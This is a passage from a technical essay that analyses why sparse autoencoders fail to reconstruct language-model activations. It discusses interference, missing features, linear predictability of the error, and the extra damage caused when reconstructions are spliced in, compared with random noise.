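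A TopK SAE uses the same number of latents on every token, so its latent count can't be used to estimate the number of active features. Its error also grows with the number of active features, as it would under interference, because the SAE omits more of them. Suppose an SAE keeps the 64 strongest features and the strengths follow an exponential distribution. With 100 perpendicular features active, the omitted ones hold about 1% of the squared length, and with 200 active they hold about 11%. FVU therefore rises by an average of 0.1 percentage points per extra feature, over three times the rise that random crosstalk predicts at 3,584 dimensions when the SAE has the right latents.

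JumpReLU SAEs avoid the fixed limit, and some newer designs adjust the number of latents to the input. In *AdaptiveK* (2025), a linear probe estimates the complexity of the text from the activation, and this score sets how many latents the SAE may use. *SoftSAE* (2026) instead learns the number during training, and the number correlates with the complexity of the text or image. These counts may track k better, but AdaptiveK's count is set by the complexity score, so a link between count and error could just be a link between complexity and error.

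Engels and colleagues dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct earlier tokens more easily. This is sensible if position affects error independently of the number of active features. But early tokens have less context and so probably fewer active features, in which case interference would also lead to lower error there, and dropping these tokens may remove part of the effect. It would be better to test whether error grows with the number of active features separately among early tokens and among late ones.

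Unusual inputs may activate more features, and they also activate features that were rare in the SAE's training data. The latents for these features, if they exist at all, are likely to have worse directions and thresholds. Controlling for token frequency helps only a little, because a common token can appear in a strange context. The average frequency of the active latents is a better control, though it misses features that have no latent.

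### A regression that could isolate crosstalk

The predicted FVU of (k − 1)/d also holds when features differ in strength, which suggests fitting

squared error = α + β‖x‖² + γk‖x‖²

across tokens, after removing any dominant direction and adding controls for position and rarity. A dense part of fixed size shows up in α. Error in proportion to the activation's squared length, such as a constant share of unlearned features, shows up in β. Random crosstalk shows up in γ, and the prediction is γ = 1/d.

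At 3,584 dimensions, 1/d is 0.00028, so each extra active feature should add 0.028 percentage points to the FVU, and going from 40 to 80 features should add 1.1 points. These figures are minimums because they leave out the error from wrongly chosen latents. With tuned thresholds, the earlier calculation gives an average increase of 0.17 points per added feature between 60 and 120 features.

The most useful tokens for this regression have activations of equal length but different numbers of active features. For example, a token with 15 features of strength 2 and one with 60 features of strength 1 both have a squared length of about 60. If the error is random crosstalk, the FVU should be 0.4% on the first and 1.6% on the second. If it comes from a constant share of unlearned features, the FVU should be the same on both.

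An effect of this size would be easy to miss. If k has a standard deviation of 20, and FVU varies between tokens for other reasons with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, k explains only about 1% of the variation in FVU, even if random crosstalk is exactly as large as predicted. The weak result for the latent count in Engels and colleagues' regressions therefore doesn't rule out a small interference effect. The effect is hard to measure because k is unknown. If k were known, about 1,300 independent tokens would be enough to put the slope four standard errors above zero. But if the latent count equals k plus unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 20, the estimated slope is only half the true one, and noise that is related to the error could even change its sign.

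Artificial data would remove this obstacle. *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average, and records which are active in each sample. The predicted slope is 1/768, or 0.13 percentage points per active feature. The benchmark's recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, so a clean test would need a wider one. Researchers can also switch off the correlations and hierarchy among the features. If γ matched 1/d with independent features but not with correlated ones, that would distinguish random from structured interference.

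For a real SAE, one could treat the SAE's own reconstruction as a new activation and pass it through the SAE again, as Engels and colleagues did for a different purpose. The active latents and their strengths are then known exactly, and no features are missing from the dictionary. One could add latents one at a time and measure how fast the error grows. One could also keep the number of latents and their strengths fixed but replace the latents with ones that rarely occur together. If interference is random, this swap should make little difference as long as the overlaps are similar in size. If interference is structured, the error should change, because the encoder has learned to correct for latents that usually occur together. This method would only test the encoder route, because a reconstruction is always a clean sum of latents.

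## Can the error be predicted from the activation?

If the SAE error were random interference, a linear map should predict only a few percent of it from the activation. Engels and colleagues found that in some SAEs a linear map predicted more than half. This counts against random interference, but less than it seems to, because the error of any well-trained SAE is partly predictable, whatever the error consists of.

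### Three regressions

The experiment covered Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with the JumpReLU SAEs of Gemma Scope, and Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama Scope, a collection of TopK SAEs with 50 active latents. Of about 247,000 activations, Engels and colleagues used a random 150,000 to fit their regressions and the other 97,000 to test them. They report R², the share of the variation in the test data that the prediction accounts for. They fitted three regressions:

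1. The size of the error: ‖SAE error‖² ≈ a·x + constant, where a is a single vector.
2. The error vector itself: SAE error ≈ Bx + constant, where B is a d × d matrix.
3. A larger SAE's error from a smaller one's: ‖larger SAE's error‖² ≈ c × ‖smaller SAE's error‖², where c is a single number.

| Target | R² | Wider SAEs | Higher average L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the error | 70 to 95% | Lower | Mostly higher |
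| Error vector | 15 to 72% | Lower | Lower |
| Larger SAE's error size | High, but lower for SAEs of very different widths | – | Not varied (about 60) |

The figures in the paper's abstract are more than 90% for the size and about half for the vector, so some of the SAEs tested did worse. The range for the size doesn't seem to hold at every depth. In SAEs with an average L0 of about 50, R² was low in the first few layers, rose to between 80 and 95%, and dropped steeply in the last few.

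Engels and colleagues ran the third regression on SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The regression's high R² is the basis for the earlier point that small and large SAEs have high error on mostly the same tokens.

### Why the size is predictable

A linear function of an activation can predict its squared length. Suppose two features have perpendicular unit directions w₁ and w₂, and strengths 2 and 3 whenever they are active. Let a = 2w₁ + 3w₂. For an activation x, a·x is 4 if only feature 1 is active and 13 if both are, which equals the squared length of x in each case.

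The prediction is less accurate when strengths vary. When each strength follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, Engels and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between the predicted and true squared lengths, but this seems to be an arithmetic error, since their formula gives 0.90.

They conclude that the error's size is predictable because the error is mostly made up of nearly perpendicular features the SAE hasn't learned. But the size of any error is predictable if each active feature adds a typical amount to it. If the SAE always reconstructs "dog" badly, a readout can predict this by giving the dog direction a large weight, whether the SAE has no dog latent or a bad one.

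Linear prediction could work for interference too. The squared error from random crosstalk grows with k(k − 1), where k is the number of active features, and this is nearly linear in k over a realistic range. If k averages 60 with a standard deviation of 20, a straight line accounts for about 95% of the variation in k(k − 1).

When there are far more features than dimensions, it is hard to read k from the activation, and equally hard to read the number of active unlearned features. If 131,072 equally common features have random directions in 3,584 dimensions and are active independently, the best linear readout explains only 3,584/131,072, or 2.7%, of the variation in how many unlearned features are active. An R² of 70 to 95% therefore means that tokens with large errors differ from the others along relatively few directions. Common features could cause this, and so could a general signal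 that the text is unusual, since Suresh and colleagues found that unusual text often has a larger reconstruction error. We couldn't tell from either explanation what the error is made of.

Engels and colleagues also found that a linear readout predicts the squared length of the activation itself almost perfectly, which they see as reassuring for the linear representation hypothesis. I put less weight on this result because, if the dominant direction that Delisle and Tan found in Gemma 2 9B persists beyond the early tokens that Engels and colleagues dropped, the readout may mostly be measuring that direction.

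### A floor under the vector's predictability

Predicting the error vector is a better test, but an R² of 30% is possible even if the SAE missed no features. This follows from a short calculation that isn't in the paper.

A linear map can predict part of the SAE's error from the activation even if the error is pure noise, because the noise is part of the activation. Suppose the SAE misses a share v of the variance along one direction in activation space, and the part it misses is uncorrelated with the part it reconstructs. The best linear guess of the error along that direction is then v times the activation, and this guess accounts for a share v of the error's variance. For example, if the SAE misses a quarter of the variance, a linear map can predict a quarter of the error's variance.

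R² over the whole space is the average of v across all directions, weighted by each direction's share of the error. It can't be lower than the overall FVU, but it can be much higher. Suppose half of the dimensions hold 80% of the variance and the other half hold 20%.

| SAE | Missed in the strong half | Missed in the weak half | FVU | Predictable share of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 24% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
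| Uneven | 10% | 80% | 24% | 57% |

The assumption that the error is uncorrelated with the reconstruction is reasonable for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, because training could otherwise lower the squared error by adjusting the latents' directions or values. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) tested one consequence of this, that making the reconstructions longer or shorter should hardly improve them, and found that it held for Gemma Scope SAEs and their own.

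The floor explains one of the trends in the first table. Wider SAEs and SAEs with a higher L0 leave less error, which lowers the floor, so we should expect R² to fall whatever the error contains. Engels and colleagues attribute the fall in R² for wider SAEs to their having fewer features left to learn. That may also be true, but the trend isn't separate evidence for it.

A dominant direction raises the minimum share of the error that is linearly predictable. If 70% of the variance lies along one direction that the SAE reconstructs perfectly, and the overall FVU is 10%, the SAE misses a third of the remaining variance, so at least a third of its error is linearly predictable. Delisle and Tan's SAEs missed between 12% and 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, depending on the model.

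### What the shrinkage check adds

The cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the predicted error and x showed that the linear map does more than undo shrinkage, and it also helps with the floor. Like shrinkage, an evenly spread error, such as that of the first SAE in the table, would give a cosine near 1, because the best prediction is a multiple of x. With a cosine of 0.5, a multiple of x accounts for only about a quarter (0.5²) of what the map predicts. The other three quarters are predictable because the SAE reconstructs some directions much worse than others. If the map predicts half of the error, for instance, only about 12 percentage points come from rescaling x.

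This part of the result counts against random interference in the encoder. In the earlier calculation, only about k/d of such interference was predictable. Even a much larger amount would be spread evenly, so the cosine would stay near 1.

Crosstalk from the model's earlier layers is harder to exclude. The estimate of a few percent assumed that the model's features are also spread evenly over the space. Suppose instead that crosstalk makes up 20% of the variance and is spread evenly over all dimensions, while the features occupy only half of them. An SAE that reconstructs the features perfectly and none of the crosstalk then misses 11% of the variance in the half with features and all of it in the other half. A linear map from the activation can predict 56% of the variance of this error, even though the crosstalk is random.

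### Could structured interference be linear?

In principle, structured interference can be highly predictable. Suppose two rare features are equally common and interfere only when both are active, and each is active on a fraction q of the tokens where the other is. A linear map that has access to both features predicts 2q/(1 + q) of their crosstalk, which is 89% when q is 0.8 and 18% when q is 0.1. For half of the error to be predictable, most of the crosstalk would have to come from features with q of at least 1/3.

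But training should remove most of the predictable crosstalk. While a latent is active in a TopK or JumpReLU SAE, its value is a linear function of x. If a linear function of x could also predict the mistakes in that value, the SAE could lower its squared error by changing the latent's encoder direction to subtract the prediction. The learned biases and separate encoder directions in Costa and Tolooshams's experiments seem to make this correction.

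The linearly predictable error in a well-trained SAE should come mostly from what no active latent represents. This could be unlearned features, the dense part of the activation, or learned features whose latents failed to activate. Interference can cause these failures by pushing a latent's pre-activation below its threshold. To contribute to this error, though, it would have to suppress the same features repeatedly, because misses that depend on a chance combination of other features aren't linearly predictable.

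The missing-feature account needs fewer extra assumptions of this kind. If the SAE has no latents for a group of features, and those features lie in directions that the learned ones rarely use, a linear map can recover them from the activation. I think this is the most natural explanation for a large part of the linearly predictable error, although dense structure that the SAE neglects would look the same.

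### The two parts of the error

Engels and colleagues call Bx the linear error and the rest of the SAE error the nonlinear error. They expected the linear error to consist mostly of the dense part and unlearned features, and the nonlinear error to be mostly introduced error. Several experiments compare the two.

The first test repeats the size regression on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error, across 329 SAEs. The squared length of the linear part was notably easier to predict from x than that of the nonlinear part. The researchers take this as a sign that the nonlinear part isn't a sparse sum of features.

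That may be right, but the linear error was almost bound to do well. If x is a sparse sum of features, then so is Bx, whatever the matrix B is:

B(f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …) = f₁(Bw₁) + f₂(Bw₂) + …

Multiplying the activation by even a matrix unrelated to the SAE would give a vector made of sparse features. The linear error's good score therefore doesn't show that it contains features the SAE missed.

The second experiment used an SAE with 16,384 latents and an average L0 of about 60, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large. They trained a new SAE on each type of error, using about 100 million tokens. The new SAEs left about 54% of the variance in the linear error unexplained, and about 59% in the nonlinear error.

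They also compared how easy the new latents were to interpret. Llama 3.1 70B read text that strongly activated a latent, wrote an explanation, and used only that explanation to predict whether the latent was active on other text. Across 1,000 random latents from each SAE, the ones trained on linear error scored about 5 percentage points higher.

These differences are in the expected direction but small. If one part were mostly clean features and the other mostly mistakes, I would expect a bigger gap than 54% versus 59%. Both parts are hard to reconstruct sparsely, and both yield latents that a language model can partly explain. Both also raise the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

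The latents from the nonlinear error may not be new features either. By definition,

nonlinear error = x − Bx − SAE(x)

so it contains the original reconstruction with a minus sign. An SAE trained on it could partly relearn the latents of the first SAE.

The SAE's own reconstruction linearly predicts 50% of the nonlinear error, but Engels and colleagues warn that this result may also be misleading, because the nonlinear error is partly a function of that reconstruction. The floor calculation shows that in a direction where the SAE misses half of the variance, the reconstruction predicts exactly half of the nonlinear error, even if the missing half is noise.

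Reconstructions of the earlier components that feed into layer 20 predict only 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error. These earlier reconstructions are correlated with the one at layer 20, so some of this predictability may have the same trivial cause. The rest might help someone trace a computation through the model.

### A test with known answers

Whether the split means anything depends on an assumption: a linear map can't predict introduced error. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that if it can, their method underestimates introduced error and overestimates the dense part. To check the method, they built artificial data on which they knew the answers:

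1. Take an SAE's reconstruction of a real activation as the new activation x′. It is a sparse sum of known directions.
2. Add Gaussian noise to x′ to imitate the dense part.
3. Pass x′ through the same SAE, with some latents switched off to imitate unlearned features.
4. Add Gaussian noise to the output to imitate introduced error.

They estimated introduced error from the nonlinear error. They estimated the dense part from the gap between the nonlinear error and the level at which total error flattens out as more latents are switched on. The table shows the correlations between these estimates and the noise they added.

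| Noise added to | Estimated dense part | Estimated introduced error |
|---|---|---|
| The activation | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| The SAE's output | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The method clearly separates the two kinds of noise in this test, but the test adds noise that is unrelated to the activation, so no linear map could predict it. Real introduced error is a function of the activation, so a linear map might predict some of it. The test therefore can't check the most important assumption, which is that introduced error can't be linearly predicted from the activation. High correlations also don't guarantee that the estimates are the right size, because an estimate that was always half the true value would have a correlation of 1.

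### Why the method fails on random directions

The method failed on simpler artificial data. Engels and colleagues generated each activation as a sum of about 100 features from a set of 100,000, with random directions in 4,000 dimensions and power-law frequencies. They imitated the SAE by leaving out some of the features, and added no noise. The error consisted only of missing features, so the nonlinear error should have been zero however many they left out.

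Instead, the variance explained by the reconstruction and the linear prediction together formed a parabola, with its lowest point where an intermediate number of features were left out.

The floor calculation accounts for this shape. If the missing features hold a share v of the variance and are spread over the same directions as the others, a linear map predicts only a share v of the error. The nonlinear error is then

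v × (1 − v)

of the total variance. This is zero when nothing or everything is missing, and it peaks at 25% when half of the variance is missing. (The power law makes the directions somewhat uneven, so the match won't be exact.)

A linear map can't separate missing features from learned ones if they share the same directions. Even if an SAE with an FVU (v) of 25% reconstructed every learned feature perfectly, its nonlinear error would be v(1 − v), or 19% of the variance, which is three quarters of its total error. The nonlinear error is therefore at best an upper limit on introduced error, as Engels and colleagues note for cases where the missing features have no linear subspace of their own.

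Measurements at different SAE widths give some evidence about whether real activations look more like the reconstructions or the random sums. With random directions, reducing the FVU from 30% to 20% would reduce the nonlinear error from 21% to 16% of the variance. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as SAEs got wider, as it would if the features learned by the wider SAEs had directions of their own. In other layers it fell somewhat, so the random-direction model may be partly right there.

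Engels and colleagues think the random data failed because it lacked the structure of real SAE latents. That seems plausible, but the successful test used latents that an SAE had already learned. Unlearned features may be more crowded together, which could be one reason the SAE hasn't learned them. I therefore trust the finding that part of the error is constant across widths more than the claim that this part is introduced error.

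The random data has the geometry assumed in the random interference calculations. If models stored their features with this geometry, the nonlinear error should have fallen with width in every layer. It did not, which is some evidence that models store their features differently.

### A partial replication on medical text

No one seems to have independently repeated all three regressions. O'Neill and colleagues came closest. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, and these SAEs explained roughly 15 to 20% more of the variance than Gemma Scope SAEs. They then repeated the first two regressions at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and found that both the size and the direction of the error were less predictable for the medical SAEs than for Gemma Scope.

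They conclude that an SAE trained on a narrow subject can learn linear features that a general one misses. The improvement in explained variance supports this, and would be hard to explain if most of the original error were random crosstalk. The fall in predictability adds little, because predictability has a lower floor when an SAE has less error. They didn't repeat the regression from small SAEs to large ones.

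*Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) proposes another way to recover missing features. The method freezes a general SAE and trains a second one on its error, using text from one subject. This would be a good test of the linear error. If the second SAE learned features the first one lacked, adding its output should remove much of the linear error and leave most of the nonlinear error.

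Some linear error may come from the SAE itself rather than from missing features. Delisle and Tan found that SAEs often rebuild the dominant direction from several latents that only partly align with it. The latents' other components are supposed to cancel, and any part that doesn't cancel becomes error that could closely follow the activation. When they removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the error in other directions fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by only 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models they tested, so this source of error is probably minor in most models.

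### Which information the SAE leaves out

The error may be uneven partly because SAEs are trained on squared error. Leaving out a direction with 100 times the variance adds 100 times as much to the loss, whether or not the model uses that direction. In one case described by Shi and colleagues, an ordinary SAE devoted 593 latents to a cluster around one high-variance direction, although replacing the activation's component along it hardly changed the model's output. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output and later activations used two latents. Latents used for such a direction aren't available for weaker ones, which then end up in the error.

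*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that SAEs with the same squared error and the same number of active latents can lose different information. In the paper's example, two reconstructions of the same two-dimensional data each distort a different coordinate by the same amount. A linear readout of either coordinate works better on the reconstruction that distorts the other coordinate.

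He then trained SAEs with an extra loss term that compares the predictions of linear readouts fitted to the original activations with those of readouts fitted to the reconstructions. With this term, the penalty for losing a direction levels off once the direction is easy to read. In one case covered by his formula, the penalty for losing a direction with 100 times the variance of another is only about four times as large.

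On one layer of GPT-2 small, with 16,384 latents and about 31 active per token, the extra term reduced the distortion of these readouts by 10.6 to 11.4% in three pairs of runs. The squared error fell only very slightly. Only about two thirds of randomly chosen readouts clearly improved. So the training objective determines part of what goes into the error, and an SAE can keep some of that information without reconstructing the activation much better overall.

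A readable direction in the error doesn't show that the model uses the information, and neither does an improved readout. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that its SAE mostly discards components perpendicular to the direction that matters for the prediction. But even a random error would be nearly perpendicular to that direction, since its cosine with any given direction in the 2,048 dimensions of the model used, Llama 3.2 1B, would typically be only 0.02. The method also uses the true next token to choose which layer's activation to reconstruct, so its errors may not resemble those of an ordinary SAE.

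Deshpande's readouts have a different limitation. He refits them after the SAE has changed the activation, but a language model's later layers have to process the reconstruction with the weights they already have.

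## Why does splicing in a reconstruction cost more than random noise?

Splicing replaces the original activation with its reconstruction before passing it to the model's later layers. If the SAE error were ordinary noise, it should degrade the model's output about as much as any other disturbance of the same size.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions with random noise in GPT-2 small, using about 2 million tokens of text and SAEs with 24,576 latents per layer. For each activation x, he measured the distance to its reconstruction and picked a random point at the same distance from x. He then replaced x with either the reconstruction or the random point and measured the KL divergence from the model's original predictions. In the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, the reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points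 and raised cross-entropy 2 to 4 times as much. The whole distribution across tokens was higher, so a few extreme tokens can't explain the difference.

The gap was smaller for the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens. The ratio there ranged from 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee had expected this, because replacing the residual stream replaces everything the earlier layers have computed, while replacing an attention output changes only one layer's contribution.

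One possible explanation is that SAE errors add up across tokens. If the SAE misses the same feature on 50 tokens, a later layer that averages over them gets the full error, while independent random errors mostly cancel. To check this, Gurnee spliced in a reconstruction at only the 32nd token of each passage. The total damage was smaller, but the reconstruction still caused more than twice the KL divergence of a random point, both at that token and (except in the last layer) at the next one.

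Gurnee also tried random perturbations matched on other properties, such as cosine similarity with x, and concluded that shrinkage did not cause the gap in the residual stream. Shrinkage was a plausible cause because it makes reconstructions too short, while random noise usually makes a vector longer. The change in length explained more of the gap for attention outputs.

The excess harm over random noise varied a lot between tokens. In a comparison of single reconstructions with 500 random points each, many reconstructions were about as harmful as the average random point and many were far worse. Token frequency did not predict the excess.

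### A fairer kind of noise

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) argues that the random points were the wrong comparison. Gurnee's noise was isotropic: it was equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and later layers are probably most sensitive to the directions that vary most.

This effect can be large. For small errors, KL divergence is roughly proportional to the error's squared length times the model's sensitivity to the error's direction. Suppose a tenth of the dimensions hold 90% of the variance, and the model is ten times as sensitive to errors there as elsewhere. Suppose also that an SAE misses 10% of the variance in those dimensions and 50% in the others, for an FVU of 14%. The table compares three errors of equal size.

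| Type of error | Share in the sensitive tenth | Cost relative to isotropic noise |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic noise | 10% | 1 |
| SAE error | 64% | 3.6 |
| Noise with the activations' covariance | 90% | 4.8 |

The SAE error here is 3.6 times as harmful as isotropic noise, which is within Gurnee's range, but less harmful than noise that varies in the same way as the activations.

Lee and Heimersheim generated the latter kind of noise by drawing two vectors from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, and subtracting one from the other. They scaled the difference to the length they wanted and added it to x. They call this a "cov-random mixture". They also tried a "real mixture", the difference between two real activations from unrelated text.

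Neither mixture includes x itself. An earlier experiment moved x towards another activation y, in the direction y − x. This adds the features of y but also removes those of x, and removing features the model is using may be especially harmful. In GPT-2 small, Lee and Heimersheim found that directions containing −x changed the predictions more than mixtures of the same length.

An SAE error usually removes some of x. When the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, its cosine similarity with x is the square root of the FVU, or 0.32 for an FVU of 10%. The corresponding value for y − x is about 0.71 if x and y are unrelated and equally long. The mixtures remove nothing from x in particular, so they are, if anything, a strict baseline for SAE error. An SAE error that does no more damage than a mixture is therefore not unusually harmful.

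Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's experiment and also found that reconstructions did much more damage than isotropic noise, but the mixtures caused nearly as much KL divergence as the reconstructions. At layer 6, the two matched closely for SAEs with a range of average L0s, but at other layers they could differ considerably. Given this variation, Engels and colleagues put it a little too strongly when they write that the effect "disappears" with the new baseline. Lee and Heimersheim also relied mainly on averages, which could hide differences between individual tokens.

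Delisle and Tan describe a dominant direction that holds about 97% of the variance in a middle layer of GPT-2 small. Noise matched to the covariance of all tokens would lie mostly along that direction, unlike SAE error. The real mixture largely avoids this problem, since only 1.4% of tokens have the extreme values that cause it and the difference between two ordinary tokens doesn't include them. The mixture gave similar results, so the new baseline probably doesn't depend on this direction.

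### Why superposition should suppress noise

A model that uses superposition would benefit from suppressing small, diffuse noise. Each layer reads features through crosstalk, and errors could grow from layer to layer unless the model removes some of that crosstalk. A threshold that filters out weak readings would help.

Suppose a model with 768 dimensions has 60 active features of strength 1, with random directions and a threshold of 0.5. Crosstalk already changes each reading by about 0.28. The effect of adding an error with a tenth of the activation's squared length depends on how that error is spread over the features.

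| Error with squared length 6 | Direct change to features | Extra crosstalk on other features |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic noise | None in particular | About 0.09 |
| Wrong strengths on all 60 active features | About 0.32 each | About 0.09 |
| Six active features missing | 1 each | About 0.09 |

Isotropic noise barely adds to the existing crosstalk. Errors in feature strength have a larger effect, but usually leave an active feature above the threshold. Missing features are the most harmful, because six features that should be active appear absent. If thresholds work like this, SAE error made up of missing features should be much more harmful than isotropic noise of the same size, with random errors in strength in between.

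Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, looked for signs of this noise suppression. They took 10-token passages and rotated the last token's activation at an early layer of GPT-2 small, keeping its length constant. They then measured the KL divergence at the output.

Turning a real activation towards a random one produced a plateau, where the predictions hardly changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When the starting point was instead an artificial activation, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions changed immediately. The model's predictions therefore seem robust to noise around real activations but not around arbitrary points.

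A reconstruction with an FVU of 10% is only about 18 degrees from the original, well inside a 40-degree plateau, but splicing it in can still make the model worse because the plateau is only roughly flat. In some of their tests, Heimersheim and Mendel treated a KL divergence of 0.5 as the edge of the plateau, and an SAE can do noticeable damage well below that.

They also found that real activations left the plateau sooner when moved towards other real activations than towards random ones. Their explanation was that the difference between two real activations is concentrated in perhaps a few hundred features, so it pushes some of them over their thresholds, while random noise changes thousands of features slightly.

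Heimersheim later lost some confidence in this second result because both directions included −x. When he and Lee used mixtures instead, real and synthetic ones had almost the same effect, even though only the real mixture should be concentrated in a limited number of features. They tried perturbations of length up to 101, longer than the average distance of about 82 between two activations, so the perturbations were large enough to push features over their thresholds. This counts against the idea that the model's response depends mainly on how many features an error is concentrated in.

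The plateaus don't depend on that comparison, but they are only indirect evidence of superposition. GPT-2 might behave oddly on artificial activations that never occurred in training, a possibility Heimersheim and Mendel mention.

### Which explanations of the error survive

Gurnee's result shows that SAE error doesn't behave like isotropic noise, so it can't be random interference spread evenly over the space. The mixtures suggest that the error may behave like noise with the same covariance as the activations. Structured interference could have that covariance because it occurs along features the model often uses.

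A random error in an active feature's strength changes how much of that feature's direction goes into the reconstruction. If common features lie mostly in a small part of the activation space, these errors will too, even though they are random. The earlier prediction that random interference should raise the loss about as much as random noise assumed evenly spread directions, and real activations don't seem to be spread that way.

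Missing features would also lie along directions the model uses, so Lee and Heimersheim's result removes one objection to interference but isn't evidence for it. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could apply the SAE error from each token to a different token with an activation of similar length. If the error mostly consists of features the SAE missed on the original token, it should do less harm on the new one, where it no longer removes anything the model needs. If it acts like generic noise, the swap should make little difference.

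### Putting back half of the error

Engels and colleagues tested whether the linearly predictable part of the error increases cross-entropy more than the rest does. They added one part or the other back to the reconstruction before splicing it in, and measured how much of the increase in cross-entropy this removed. The SAEs were on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and had an average L0 of about 60 or a width of 16,384 latents.

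One estimate of each part's expected contribution was based on its average length, and another on the share of the missing variance it restored. Both estimates were reasonably accurate for both parts, although the linear error may have contributed slightly more than expected.

Adding the nonlinear error back helped about as much as expected from its size. Random crosstalk from the encoder should be almost entirely nonlinear, but if the nonlinear error were mostly diffuse crosstalk that later layers could filter out, adding it back should have helped very little. The nonlinear error must therefore affect directions the model uses, whether it comes from interference, a poor dictionary or missing structure.

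The result also gives little sign of a sharp threshold at this scale, since the damage seems to decrease gradually as the error shrinks. If the full error were just large enough to push the model off a plateau, restoring either half might have removed nearly all of the damage, but it did not.

### Why "loss recovered" makes SAEs look better

"Loss recovered", the usual measure of the damage from splicing, makes that damage look smaller than it is. It usually compares the reconstruction with a baseline that sets the activation to zero. That baseline destroys everything the model has computed up to that layer, so almost any reasonable reconstruction looks good by comparison.

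It is more informative to ask how much training the damage undoes. Language models improve slowly as developers spend more computing power on training them, or compute for short. Suppose a model's loss is proportional to its training compute raised to the power −0.05. If the loss is 2 normally and 12 with the activation set to zero, the scores look like this:

| Equivalent training compute | Loss with the reconstruction | Loss recovered |
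|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 100% |
| 10% | 2.24 | 97.6% |
| 1% | 2.52 | 94.8% |
| 0.1% | 2.83 | 91.7% |

An SAE that scores above 90% could therefore make the model perform like one trained with a thousandth of the compute. The same rise in loss matters more in a better model. Under this formula, a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is equivalent to cutting training compute 300-fold, while a rise from 4.5 to 5.0 is equivalent to cutting it only eightfold.

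Gao and colleagues spliced their largest SAE, which has 16 million latents, into GPT-4 at a single layer. It recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss relative to setting the activation to zero, but the resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, also note that good SAEs typically recover 80 to 99% of the loss, but warn that recovering 80% can leave a model performing like a much smaller one. They tested GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model predicts a passage's last word. It got 26.6% right without an SAE. Splicing in reconstructions reduced this accuracy appreciably at late layers but hardly at all at early ones.

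They also found a cause of damage unrelated to superposition. The SAEs were trained on 128-token passages, and beyond that length their reconstruction error, their L0 and the damage from splicing all rose sharply. This can't explain Gurnee's result, because his passages were no longer than 128 tokens, but it could inflate the damage measured in other experiments.

### Errors on a few important tokens

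Delisle and Tan measured how much splicing in a reconstruction increases cross-entropy in nine models, using TopK SAEs with 64 active latents at a middle layer. They then repeated the measurement with their "bypass", which removes the dominant direction before the SAE and adds it back afterwards. The increases below are in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

| Model | FVU outside the dominant direction | Reduction in this FVU with bypass | Cost of splicing | Reduction in cost with bypass |
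|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 14.1% | 2.2% | 0.081 | 8.3% |
| Pythia-70M | 11.3% | 0.9% | 0.176 | 0.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 14.9% | 1.4% | 0.159 | 7.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.7% | 1.6% | 0.108 | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28.4% | 1.9% | 0.238 | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.5% | 4.9% | 0.089 | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.0% | 33.9% | 0.115 | 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20.8% | 1.2% | 0.089 | 4.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7% | 0.8% | 0.080 | 2.8% |

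Across models, the size of the error poorly predicts how much splicing degrades performance. Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia-6.9B have similar FVUs outside the dominant direction, but splicing degrades Pythia almost three times as much. In seven of the nine models, the bypass also reduced the degradation by a larger percentage than it reduced the error, so the part of the error it removed was more harmful than average. However, the degradation figures come from one training run per model, and the smaller differences may be noise.

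The reason may be that the bypass helps most on tokens with extreme activations. These are often attention sinks, which receive a lot of attention from other tokens regardless of their own meaning. On the 1.4% of tokens with extreme activations in GPT-2, the ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents to rebuild the dominant direction. The bypass freed these latents for other content and cut the remaining squared error on those tokens by 57%, compared with 2% on ordinary tokens. Because many other tokens attend to the sinks, even a few errors there could affect predictions throughout the passage.

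Several latents jointly rebuild the dominant direction, and their components outside that direction have to cancel, which resembles structured interference. Delisle and Tan took the 50 most important latents in each of four models and removed only the part of each latent's contribution outside the dominant direction. This did 88 to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent, which is consistent with the loss of this cancellation. But it is not evidence that the language model uses superposition, because the SAE is using several overlapping latents to represent a single direction.

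### Larger errors that do less damage

If the increase in loss depends on where in activation space the error lies, one SAE could reconstruct activations less accurately than another and still preserve the model's predictions better. Gao and colleagues found a weaker version of this in GPT-2 small, where TopK SAEs raised the loss less than other designs with the same squared error.

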